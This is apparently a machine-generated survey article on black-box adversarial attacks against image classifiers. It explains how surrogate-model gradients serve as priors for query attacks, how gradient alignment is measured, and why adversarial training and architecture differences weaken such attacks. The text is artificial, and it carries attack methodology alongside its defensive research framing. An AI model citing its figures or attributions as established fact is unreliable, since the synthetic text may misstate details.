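# Why surrogate-gradient priors fail against adversarially trained and architecturally different image classifiers

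## Surrogate models, score queries and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would notice little or no change. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the classifier, so they submit an image as a query, read the scores the classifier returns, and adjust the image. This can take thousands of queries for a single image, so much of the research aims to reduce that number. One method uses a surrogate model, another classifier to which the attacker has full access. The attacker finds the direction in which the surrogate is most vulnerable and guesses that the target model, the classifier under attack, is vulnerable in the same direction. This guess is often good for ordinary classifiers, but it is much worse for classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. It is also worse when the surrogate and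 the target have different architectures.

### Gradients, budgets and access

A classifier takes an image x, a list of D numbers (one for each pixel and colour channel), and returns a score for every class. Its loss f(x, y) is a number that grows as the scores fit the correct label y less well. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The input gradient ∇f(x) is useful for this because, among all tiny steps of equal Euclidean length, the step along it raises the loss most. It is a vector whose D entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the image increases.

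The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change the image, as measured by a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single colour value may move by more than ε. The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, is 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step scale of ordinary image files. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses an ℓ2 budget of √(0.001·D), where D is the number of colour values in the image. This is enough to move every colour value by about 8/255.

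Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to spend the budget. It repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + η · g_t )

Here g_t is the input gradient at the current image, scaled to length one for an ℓ2 budget or reduced to its signs for an ℓ∞ budget; η is the step size; and Π moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step has overshot. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.)

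Computing g_t requires the model's architecture and weights. A white-box attacker has both and can compute the exact gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker has neither. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) divides black-box attacks mainly by what the attacker gets from a query: the full vector of class scores, or only the winning label. Attacking is harder with only the label. With scores, the attacker can compute the loss at any image using one query, and most of the mathematics of surrogate priors assumes this.

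### Transfer attacks and query attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD using only the surrogate's exact gradients, then submits the finished image to the target. The target often misclassifies it too, because classifiers that learn the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one. In the earliest version of the method, the attacker sent images to the target and trained a local classifier on the images and the returned labels. Cheng and colleagues point out that a transfer attack has no way to adjust. If the surrogate's gradient leads to a region where the target still classifies correctly, the attack continues anyway.

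A query attack uses the target's scores instead of a surrogate. It could estimate the gradient accurately one entry at a time, but this would take far too many queries. For each entry, the attack would raise one colour value by a small amount σ and query the target, lower the original value by σ and query again, then divide the difference in loss by 2σ. Inception-v3, a common ImageNet target, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, so D is 268,203. One gradient would therefore take more than half a million queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

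Random gradient-free estimation (RGF) probes along random directions instead. The attacker draws q random unit vectors u₁, …, u_q and computes

ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ { [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x)] / σ } · uᵢ

The fraction approximates the slope of the loss along uᵢ, so multiplying it by uᵢ approximates the component of the gradient along uᵢ. The estimate ĝ is the mean of these components over all q directions. On average, ĝ points exactly along the true gradient. It is shorter by a factor of D, but this doesn't matter because PGD rescales the gradient. Computing ĝ takes q + 1 queries, one for each direction and one for f(x).

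The difficulty lies in how little of the gradient any random direction catches. In D dimensions the squared cosine between a random unit vector and a fixed one averages 1/D, so a single probe recovers about one part in 268,000 of the gradient's squared length. For q probes the theorem that Cheng and colleagues prove about the error of such estimators reduces, when the directions are uniformly random, to a simple formula for the estimate quality Q, the share of the squared gradient norm that the estimator recovers:

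Q = q / (D + q − 1)

With q = 50, the setting used in the experiments, Q is just under 0.0002, and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly 0.014. Raising Q to one half would take about 268,000 queries, about as many as testing each colour value separately.

RGF works against standard models, meaning models trained only on clean images, even though each step makes little progress. A short step of length η in a direction whose cosine with the gradient is c raises the loss by about η · c · ‖∇f(x)‖, so an estimate with a cosine of 0.014 makes a little over 1% of the progress that the true gradient would make. Cheng and colleagues tested plain RGF against Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Its attack success rate (the share of images whose classification the attack changes within its limits) was 97.7%, and the successful attacks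 needed 1,309 queries on average, or about 26 steps.

Query attacks can also become more efficient without a surrogate. When the same researchers drew their random directions on a coarse grid of 50 × 50 cells and enlarged them to the size of the image, the average against Inception-v3 fell to 910 queries. Square Attack does not estimate gradients. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it starts with vertical stripes of colour at the limit of the budget, then tries squares at random positions and keeps a square only if the target's score for the correct class falls relative to the highest-scoring wrong class. Whether a surrogate helps therefore depends on which of these methods it is compared with.

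### The surrogate's gradient as a prior

A surrogate supplies a full gradient without any queries, but that gradient may not suit the target, whereas queries give accurate information about the target a little at a time. An attack can combine the two by using the surrogate's gradient as a transfer prior, a starting guess that queries then correct. The guess need not be very good. By the arithmetic above, a surrogate direction whose cosine with the target's gradient is only 0.1 already recovers 1% of that gradient's squared norm, about fifty times what 50 random probes recover. This cosine is called gradient alignment (α), and a prior's value depends almost entirely on it.

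Checking the guess also takes only one additional query. If v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one, [f(x + σv) − f(x)]/σ estimates the slope of the target's loss along v. A slope near zero suggests that the surrogate's gradient is of little use at this image, but deciding what counts as near zero also requires an estimate of the length of the target's gradient.

Cheng and colleagues built this into P-RGF, which is RGF with its random directions biased toward the surrogate's gradient. With a standard ResNet-152 as surrogate, the bias reduced the average number of queries from 1,309 to 745 against Inception-v3, from 749 to 331 against VGG-16, and from 673 to 265 against ResNet-50. The proportional saving was largest (61%) for ResNet-50, a smaller model from the surrogate's family, and smallest (43%) for Inception-v3. Three targets are too few to establish a rule, and all three were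 standard models.

Other hybrid attacks also use surrogates to narrow the search and queries to choose among the remaining candidates, but they use the surrogates differently. BASES attacks a weighted ensemble of surrogates and adjusts the weights based on the target's responses. TREMBA trains an image generator on surrogates, then searches the generator's low-dimensional input space by querying the target.

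### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence that most disturbs this arrangement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as an optimisation problem with an attack inside it:

min over θ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and f_θ is its loss. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the current model's loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation. The trainer approximates the inner problem with a few steps of PGD on each batch (three is common on ImageNet), updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats. Because of the extra gradient passes, adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

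This procedure should produce a robust model, whose answers stay stable within the perturbation budget. Computing the exact worst case is intractable for networks of any useful size, so researchers attack the model and report its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it. AutoAttack, the standard test, is a fixed ensemble of three white-box attacks and Square Attack, and it needs no tuning for individual models. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended models by robust accuracy. It excludes defences that rely on randomness, on gradients that vanish, or on an optimisation loop at test time, because such defences often just make gradient attacks harder to run.

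| ImageNet model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞, 4/255) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76.52% | 0.00% | Croce and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, 2020 | adversarial | 64.02% | 34.96% | Croce and colleagues |
| Swin-L (MIMIR) | adversarial | 78.62% | 59.68% | Croce and colleagues |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | adversarial, with over a billion extra images | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

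The two ResNet-50s share an architecture, so the comparison between them is fairly direct. The robust one is 12.5 points less accurate on unaltered images and 35 points more accurate under attack. Newer robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched each of the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench with a standard model of the same architecture and found a mean loss of 8.52 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39.

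Adversarial training also gives a model narrower benefits than the word "robust" suggests. On small CIFAR-10 photographs under the heaviest simulated fog, a standard classifier scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, although adversarial training helps on average across the corruptions in that test set. Robust models also don't classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of robust models disagreed and asked 60 people to label them. Seventeen other robust models matched the participants' choices 67.3% of the time, while the participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

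Rankings differ on which model tops the ImageNet leaderboard. Bunzel puts a MeanSparse Swin-L first, with 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench's table of downloadable models lists that model at 58.92%, behind MIMIR's Swin-L, probably because the project prefers the lowest credible figure from any attack. The choice of test images can also produce differences of this size. The Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues took from RobustBench scores 62.3% on one sample of 1,000 images and 59.56% on the leaderboard's 5,000. The leaderboard understates what adversarial training can do, because its newest entry dates from 2024 and neither ranking includes the ViT-g/14 that reached 71.0%.

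The leading models also differ in architecture from the usual surrogate. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, whereas Swin-L and ViT-g/14 are transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another. If an attack that uses an ordinary ResNet as its surrogate performs poorly against one of these models, that result alone does not show whether the difference in training or the difference in architecture is responsible.

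Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, report that the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack that draws on many variants of its surrogate, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was a robust model from 2020. LGV doesn't query the target to correct its directions, so the drop shows how badly the surrogate's directions fit the robust model, but not whether a query attack could still make some use of them. The remaining questions are why the surrogate's gradient loses its value when the target has had adversarial training or has a different architecture, and at what point using it takes more queries than attacking without a surrogate.

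## How gradient alignment is measured and how much of it an attack needs

Whether the cause is the target's training or its architecture, a surrogate's loss of value shows up in one number, the gradient alignment α. Written out, this cosine is

α = v · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

Here v is again the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. α is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each image has its own α, so a single figure for a pair of models is an average over images.

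### What a step along the surrogate's gradient gains

Suppose an attacker who sends no queries and has an ℓ2 budget of ε spends all of it on one step along v. Close to the image the target's loss is nearly linear, so it rises by

Δf ≈ ε · v · ∇f(x) = ε · α · ‖∇f(x)‖

A white-box attack would gain ε · ‖∇f(x)‖, so the transfer attack achieves a fraction α of that gain. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this ratio to explain why the cosine had predicted transfer well in earlier experiments.

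The ratio is exactly α only under an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every colour value by ε in the direction of the surrogate gradient's sign, so only the signs have to match. The attack's progress, as a fraction of white-box progress, is the share of the target's total absolute gradient on colour values where the two signs agree, minus the share where they disagree. If the signs agree on colour values that account for 55% of the total, the attack makes 10% of the white-box progress.

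The gain also depends on the length of the target's gradient, which the choice of surrogate cannot change. Demontis and colleagues trained small neural networks on handwritten digits with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the input gradients shrank and the error rate under attack fell. A transfer attack can therefore fail even when the surrogate's gradient is well aligned with the target's, if the target's gradient is very short. This makes α useful for ranking surrogates against one target, but not for ranking targets by vulnerability.

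### Positive, negative and near-zero alignment

When α is 0.1, a transfer attack makes a tenth of the white-box progress. When α is −0.1, the same step lowers the target's loss and makes the correct answer more secure, and an attacker who sends no queries can't tell. A query attacker can check with one query whether the loss falls along v and, if it does, step along −v instead. An α of −0.1 is therefore as useful to them as 0.1, so Cheng and colleagues assume in their analysis that α is never negative and reverse v whenever it is.

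The sign of a probe direction doesn't affect RGF's estimate, because the estimator multiplies each direction by the slope along it, and reversing the direction also reverses the slope. The sign does matter when a method uses v itself as its gradient estimate, as P-RGF does when α is large enough that random probes wouldn't improve the estimate enough to justify their queries.

Only an α near zero is uninformative, and "near zero" is relative to the alignment of a random direction. For an Inception-v3 input, the typical cosine between a random direction and the gradient is about 1/√D, or 0.002, so even a surrogate with an α of 0.02 is ten times better aligned than chance.

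To compute α from the slope along v, a query attacker also needs the length of the target's gradient. The squared slope along a random unit vector averages ‖∇f(x)‖²/D, so Cheng and colleagues measure the slope along 10 random directions, average the squares, multiply by D and take the square root. With 10 directions, the estimated length and α are each typically off by about a fifth, but this error cannot change the sign of α. Because the length changes slowly, they measure it again only every tenth step. Measuring α takes about two queries per step, compared with 50 for estimating the gradient.

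### How much of the gradient a set of queries recovers

Whether a given α is useful depends on how much of the gradient the same queries would recover without a surrogate. The theorem used to derive Q, the estimate quality of plain RGF, applies to any estimator of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues measure an estimate by its expected squared distance from the true gradient, after scaling the estimate by the constant that minimizes this distance. They allow the scaling because PGD uses only the estimate's direction. The theorem shows that this distance is 1 − Q times the squared norm of the true gradient.

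Let g be the target's gradient scaled to length one, and let C be the average of uuᵀ over the distribution from which the attacker draws the probe directions u. C is a D × D matrix that records how much of the probing goes in each direction. With q probes,

Q = (gᵀCg)² / [ (1 − 1/q) · gᵀC²g + (1/q) · gᵀCg ]

The proof starts with a single probe, which returns (u · g)u, in units of the gradient's length, when the probing distance σ is tiny. The mean of this vector is Cg, and its mean squared length is gᵀCg because u has length one. Averaging q independent probes leaves the mean at Cg but changes the mean squared length to the expression in the square brackets. The first term of that expression comes from the mean, and the second comes from sampling noise, which shrinks as q grows. With the best constant, the recovered share is the squared overlap between Cg and g divided by the mean squared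 length, which equals Q.

The theorem assumes that the loss is differentiable at x and that σ approaches zero. In the experiments, σ changes a typical colour value by about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a fortieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

If the directions are uniformly random, C is the identity matrix divided by D. Then gᵀCg = 1/D and gᵀC²g = 1/D², and the theorem reduces to the earlier formula for plain RGF:

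Q = (1/D²) / [ (1 − 1/q)/D² + 1/(qD) ] = q / (D + q − 1)

Suppose instead that the attacker uses only the surrogate's gradient. All the probing goes along v, so C = vvᵀ. Both gᵀCg and gᵀC²g then equal α², and Q = α² whatever the number of queries. The surrogate's gradient therefore beats q random queries when

α² > q / (D + q − 1)

For Inception-v3 and q = 50, the square root of the right-hand side is 0.0137, which corresponds to an angle of 89.2 degrees. A surrogate gradient whose cosine similarity with the target gradient is above 0.0137 is a better direction than the one that 50 random queries produce.

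Solving the same formula for q gives α²(D − 1)/(1 − α²), the number of random queries equivalent to a surrogate's gradient. This number depends heavily on image size. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 in colour, and MNIST images are 28 × 28 in greyscale.

| Alignment α | Estimate quality Q | Inception-v3 input (D = 268,203) | CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) | MNIST (D = 784) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 27 queries | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
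| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 107 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 672 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2,709 | 31 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 11,175 | 128 | 33 |

The break-even cosine of 0.0137 applies to a choice between random probes and the surrogate's gradient alone. Combining the two can beat either, and P-RGF stops sending random probes only when α reaches about 0.019.

A surrogate's gradient also needs to be better aligned if the attacker has a better way to query. When Cheng and colleagues draw random directions on a coarse 50 × 50 grid, they search only d = 7,500 dimensions, and the quality becomes A²q/(d + q − 1), where A² is the share of the gradient's squared norm that lies within the grid's patterns. If A² were 0.25, 50 queries would reach a cosine of about 0.041, and a surrogate's gradient would need three times as much alignment to match them.

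### Near-orthogonal gradients that still help

These thresholds explain two early findings that seem to contradict P-RGF's success in saving queries with a local model's gradients. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared the gradients of five ImageNet models: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (a predecessor of Inception-v3). The average cosines between different models were all close to zero, and they concluded that the gradients were almost orthogonal for most images. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, had hoped that local models could direct a gradient search on the target. They ran white-box attacks on local models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the local and target gradients at the images produced along the way. These cosines were also close to zero, and they judged a "naïve combination"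 of the two gradients not feasible.

Most of the contradiction comes from assuming that a cosine close to zero is useless. A cosine of 0.05 is an angle of 87 degrees, which is almost orthogonal, but on an Inception-v3 input it is as useful as 672 random queries. A query attack depends on α², so a surrogate with an α of 0.05 on half of the images and −0.05 on the other half is equally useful on all of them, although its mean cosine is zero. For a query attack, the root mean square of α is therefore a better summary than the mean.

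Image size accounts for another part. On CIFAR-10 a surrogate needs an α of 0.127 to match 50 random queries, and on MNIST it needs 0.245. The near-zero cosines that Suya and colleagues found therefore fall further short of what an attacker needs than the same cosines would on ImageNet. Their conclusion covered only simple combinations of the gradients, and they left open whether more sophisticated methods could work. They also noted that Cheng and colleagues had tested only untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success. Targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong label, are harder.

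Both groups also found that surrogates whose gradients were almost orthogonal to the target's could still produce images that fooled it. Liu and colleagues took one step along each model's gradient on 100 images, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 colour scale. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% on the model that supplied the gradient, and to between 7% and 25% on the other four. Gaussian noise was much less effective. Liu and colleagues' perturbation was almost three times as large as the one Cheng and colleagues allow, and a longer step partly makes up for a small α.

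In experiments by Suya and colleagues, a score-based attack on a standard CIFAR-10 model needed 1,203 queries per adversarial example when it started from the original images. It needed 276 when it started from images that already fooled the local models, partly because 63.6% of those images fooled the target immediately.

Near-orthogonality between surrogates has an advantage when their gradients are combined. If k surrogates have mutually orthogonal gradients, each with the same cosine α with the target's gradient, the sum of their unit gradients has a cosine of α√k. Four surrogates with an α of 0.02 would reach 0.04 together, and because the number of queries a prior is worth grows roughly with α², the combination would be worth four times as many queries as one surrogate. This idealised calculation fits another result in Liu and colleagues' study. Attack images optimised against four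 of the five models at once left the fifth with at most 6% accuracy, although their perturbations were smaller than those optimised against single models (about 17 steps instead of 22 or 23).

### Whether alignment predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested the cosine as a predictor on small models. Their main task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, random forests, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. The target and the surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each. The attacker sent no queries, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

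For each pair of models, they compared the mean α on unaltered test images with two outcomes. The first was the correlation between the perturbations optimised against the surrogate and against the target. The second was the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a white-box attack. Under the linear argument, α should track this ratio. Alignment correlated significantly with each outcome, by both a standard and a rank-based correlation coefficient. They found the same on DREBIN, a dataset of malicious and legitimate Android apps, using 5,000 features per app.

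These experiments were an easy test for the predictor, because three of the five kinds of model that have gradients (linear support vector machines, logistic classifiers and ridge classifiers) are linear. Under the loss these attacks used, a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, apart from a sign that depends on the label. For a pair of such classifiers, α therefore keeps its clean-image value throughout the attack, and the linear approximation is exact. None of this is true of a ResNet on ImageNet, so the correlations support the principle but are little evidence of how well one cosine predicts transfer between deep networks.

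In the same experiments, strongly regularised surrogates had gradients that aligned better with the targets' on average, and their attacks transferred better than those of weakly regularised surrogates of the same kind. The amount of training data mattered less. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data produced attacks that transferred about as well.

A correlation across existing models could also come from some other property that well-aligned pairs share, so changing the alignment directly gives stronger evidence. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) did this by training 16 pairs of LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, on MNIST. Eight pairs were trained to have parallel Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel), and the other eight to have orthogonal ones. On a measure the paper calls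 relevant transfer, the median success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and about 17% for the orthogonal pairs. Orthogonal gradients therefore reduced transfer but did not stop it altogether, though this result comes from very small networks.

The approach appears to work on larger networks too. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that attack images made on other ImageNet architectures fooled a VGG-16 with deliberately misaligned gradients less often than they fooled an ordinary VGG-16. This held for every combination of source model and attack tested.

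### What one cosine leaves out

The cosine at the clean image describes only an attack's first step. Cheng and colleagues found that the average cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the gradient of Inception-v3 fell over the course of their attacks, so the surrogate was most useful at the start. Using a single measurement of α throughout would therefore overrate the surrogate in later steps. P-RGF measures α again at each step.

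Even the sign of α becomes a weaker guide over larger distances. Liu and colleagues took one image of an anemone fish and drew the region that each of their five models classified correctly, on a plane spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction orthogonal to it. All five regions were narrower along the gradient than along the random direction, including on the side where VGG-16's loss should fall, because the gradient changes direction over a large enough distance and the loss eventually rises again. A pure transfer attack with a negative α should fail if its steps are small, but a large step in the wrong direction may still cross the decision boundary. This is one image, so it only illustrates the possibility.

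The linear argument also implies that the ratio of a transferred attack's effect to a white-box attack's effect is at most one, but real attacks can exceed this limit. Demontis and colleagues found ratios above one when the attacker altered training data instead of test images. They attribute this to surrogates with smoother losses, on which an attack can avoid the poor local optima that trap a white-box attack on the target.

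Suya and colleagues suggest that the gradients of deep networks are highly sensitive to small changes in the input, which would lower the cosine between two models' gradients even if their losses had a similar shape on a larger scale. If so, averaging a surrogate's gradient over nearby images should raise α, because the average keeps the broad slope and cancels much of the local variation. Cheng and colleagues use a smoothed surrogate gradient to attack defended classifiers, which they say works better against them.

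Finally, α depends on the loss as well as on the networks. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, with weights that come from the model's class probabilities. If the most likely wrong class differs between the surrogate and the target, their loss gradients point toward different wrong classes, even if the two networks compute their class scores in similar ways.

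Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries*, remove this mismatch by changing the surrogate's loss so that the class scores have the same weights in both models. They report that with fewer than ten queries per image, their attacks improved ImageNet success rates by 16.1% under ℓ2 budgets and 31.3% under ℓ∞ budgets over four earlier attacks that use surrogate priors. Those earlier attacks also needed 1.2 to 2.9 times fewer queries when they used the new losses. An attacker can therefore raise α without replacing the surrogate, and a low α measured with the ordinary loss may partly reflect a difference between the two models in which wrong class is most likely.

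## What adversarial training does to alignment with standard surrogates

An attacker can choose the surrogate's loss but not how the target was trained. Attacks that rely on a standard surrogate almost stop working when the target was adversarially trained. Part of the reason may be that the target's gradient turns away from the surrogate's, which lowers α. The target's gradient also gets shorter, which reduces an attack's gain in every direction but does not make the surrogate a worse guide to the gradient's direction.

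### Brittle features that standard models share

In the best-known explanation, training on clean images rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that people don't notice and that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call these non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. If different standard models learn the same ones, reversing them raises the loss of all these models, so their gradients share a component. In adversarial training, the inner attack reverses these features in every batch, so the model learns to ignore them. A standard surrogate's gradient therefore points largely along patterns that the robust target ignores.

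A toy example shows how much adversarial training can reduce gradient alignment. Suppose an image has one strong input, which averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 100,000 faint inputs, which average 0.01 and −0.01. All of them have the same amount of random noise. The best linear classifier for clean data weights each input in proportion to its average, so its mean score for the correct class is 1 + 100,000 × 0.01² = 11, of which the faint inputs contribute 10. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255, or 0.0157, lowers that score by 0.0157 × (1 + 100,000 × 0.01) = 15.7, which makes it negative. The attack can also reverse the sign of every faint input's average, so the best classifier under attack uses only the strong input. The cosine similarity between the two classifiers' gradients is 1/√11, or 0.30.

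More generally, α² cannot exceed the share of the surrogate's squared gradient norm that lies on features the target still uses, which is 1/11 in the toy example. The example can make ℓ∞ attacks look easier than they are. These attacks need only the right signs, and in the example the surrogate has the right sign on the one input that matters. In real images, features share pixels, so the brittle part of the gradient can also determine most of the signs.

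Ilyas and colleagues tested whether brittle features carry real information. They perturbed each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, relabelled it as that class, and trained a new classifier on the results. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier scored 63.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would score 10%. They also found that a ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from images perturbed with that model, which links these features to transfer.

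In a reply the same year, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one model but did not transfer to others. A classifier trained on the relabelled perturbed images did not learn to classify ordinary ones. Some adversarial directions are therefore specific to one model. This doesn't refute the shared-features explanation for attacks that do transfer, but it fits the near-orthogonal gradients of standard models better than a simple version of that explanation does. Most of a standard model's gradient may be specific to that model, with only a small part shared. If so, the attacker relies entirely on a small overlap that adversarial training can remove. A fall in α from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the number of random queries that a surrogate can replace by a factor of about 25.

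Plots of input gradients also support the claim that adversarial training suppresses brittle features. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of robust models follow the outlines of objects, a property called perceptual alignment, while those of standard models look like noise. The plots suggest that robust models respond to different patterns, but they don't measure the cosine similarity between these gradients and those of any particular surrogate. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found perceptually aligned gradients in classifiers that average their predictions over noisy copies of the image. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to get such gradients, and averaging away fine detail may be enough.

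### Shorter gradients and smoother losses

Adversarial training also acts on the size of the gradient. By the linear argument of Demontis and colleagues, the strongest attack within a small ℓ∞ budget raises the loss by about ε · ‖∇f(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. Putting this in place of the inner maximisation shows that the trainer is approximately minimising

f(x) + ε · ‖∇f(x)‖₁

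which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. A transfer attack therefore gains less against the resulting model even if α has not changed.

Shrinking a gradient evenly leaves its cosine with the surrogate's gradient unchanged, but the penalty on gradient size acts unevenly. In the toy classifier, the faint inputs contribute 1,000 to the sum of absolute weights and the strong input contributes 1, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the faint inputs. The penalty therefore changes the gradient's direction as well as its size, and for a linear model the explanations based on brittle features and gradient size describe the same change.

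Standard surrogates and adversarially trained targets can also differ in curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measure a model's smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to the image, averaged over images. A smaller value means a smoother model. If a standard surrogate's gradient varies sharply between nearby images, as Suya and colleagues suggest, and a smooth robust target's does not, α will be low for a reason other than brittle features. Averaging the surrogate's gradient over nearby images should then raise α. Averaging should do less about brittle features, because the surrogate responds to them in much the same way at neighbouring images.

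### A change in the training distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a third cause of the fall in alignment. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values. This region is called the image manifold, and adversarial examples lie off it. A model trained on them learns from a different data distribution than a standard model, and the authors hypothesise that this shift, rather than robustness itself, makes the two models' gradients less alike.

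In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten classes of ImageNet), surrogates were adversarially trained with increasing ℓ2 budgets and used to attack standard targets. As the training budget grew, the surrogates became steadily smoother and their gradients less similar to the targets'. The surrogate was the robust model in these experiments, but cosine similarity is symmetric, so the drop in gradient similarity also applies to a standard surrogate and a robust target. The success of the attack does not carry over, because it also depends on the target's margins and gradient lengths.

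To test the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues changed the training data in four ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, Cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another, Cutout blanks out a patch, and label smoothing softens the labels. All four made the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's, and stronger settings generally had a larger effect. None of these methods trains the model against small worst-case perturbations, so alignment can fall even when brittle features aren't suppressed, although adversarial training may still reduce alignment partly by suppressing them.

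The experiments also suggest that smoothness alone does not make gradients more similar. Label smoothing made the models smoother on both datasets, while the other three augmentations mostly made them less smooth on CIFAR-10, but gradient similarity fell in every case. Four kinds of gradient regularisation, which penalise gradients or sharp minima without changing the data, all made models smoother but differed in their effect on similarity. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, gave the highest similarity, even though penalties on the input gradient produced smoother models.

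### Measured cosines

Researchers have published far more success rates than gradient cosines for standard surrogates against robust targets. Djilani and colleagues made the most direct comparison, computing the cross-entropy gradient of each surrogate and each target on 1,000 ImageNet images and averaging the cosine for every pair. Robust targets were better aligned with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when the robust surrogate had a very different architecture and size. All three explanations predict this ordering, so it does not help to choose between them.

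*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that, with a momentum-based attack, the average gradient cosine was 0.185 among the surrogates and 0.024 between the surrogates and the held-out models. An attack designed to exploit weaknesses common to all the surrogates raised the cosine with the held-out models to 0.032. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet input, the surrogate's direction would then be equivalent to about 154 random queries, up from about 87. These cosines are averages over all the held-out models, so they don't separate the effect of the models' training from that of their architecture.

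### Success rates against robust targets

Djilani and colleagues also ran the most systematic test of attacks with standard surrogates. They ran untargeted attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In the main comparisons, every single-surrogate attack used a standard WideResNet-50-2, a wider relative of ResNet-50. BASES used ten standard surrogates and TREMBA used four. Square used no surrogate and was allowed 1,000 queries per image. The targets included a standard and a robust ResNet-50, which differ only in training, and a robust Swin-L.

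| Attack | Surrogate | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | none (mostly white-box) | about 100% | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square | none | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| TREMBA | four standard models | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| LGV | one standard model | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | ten standard models | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |

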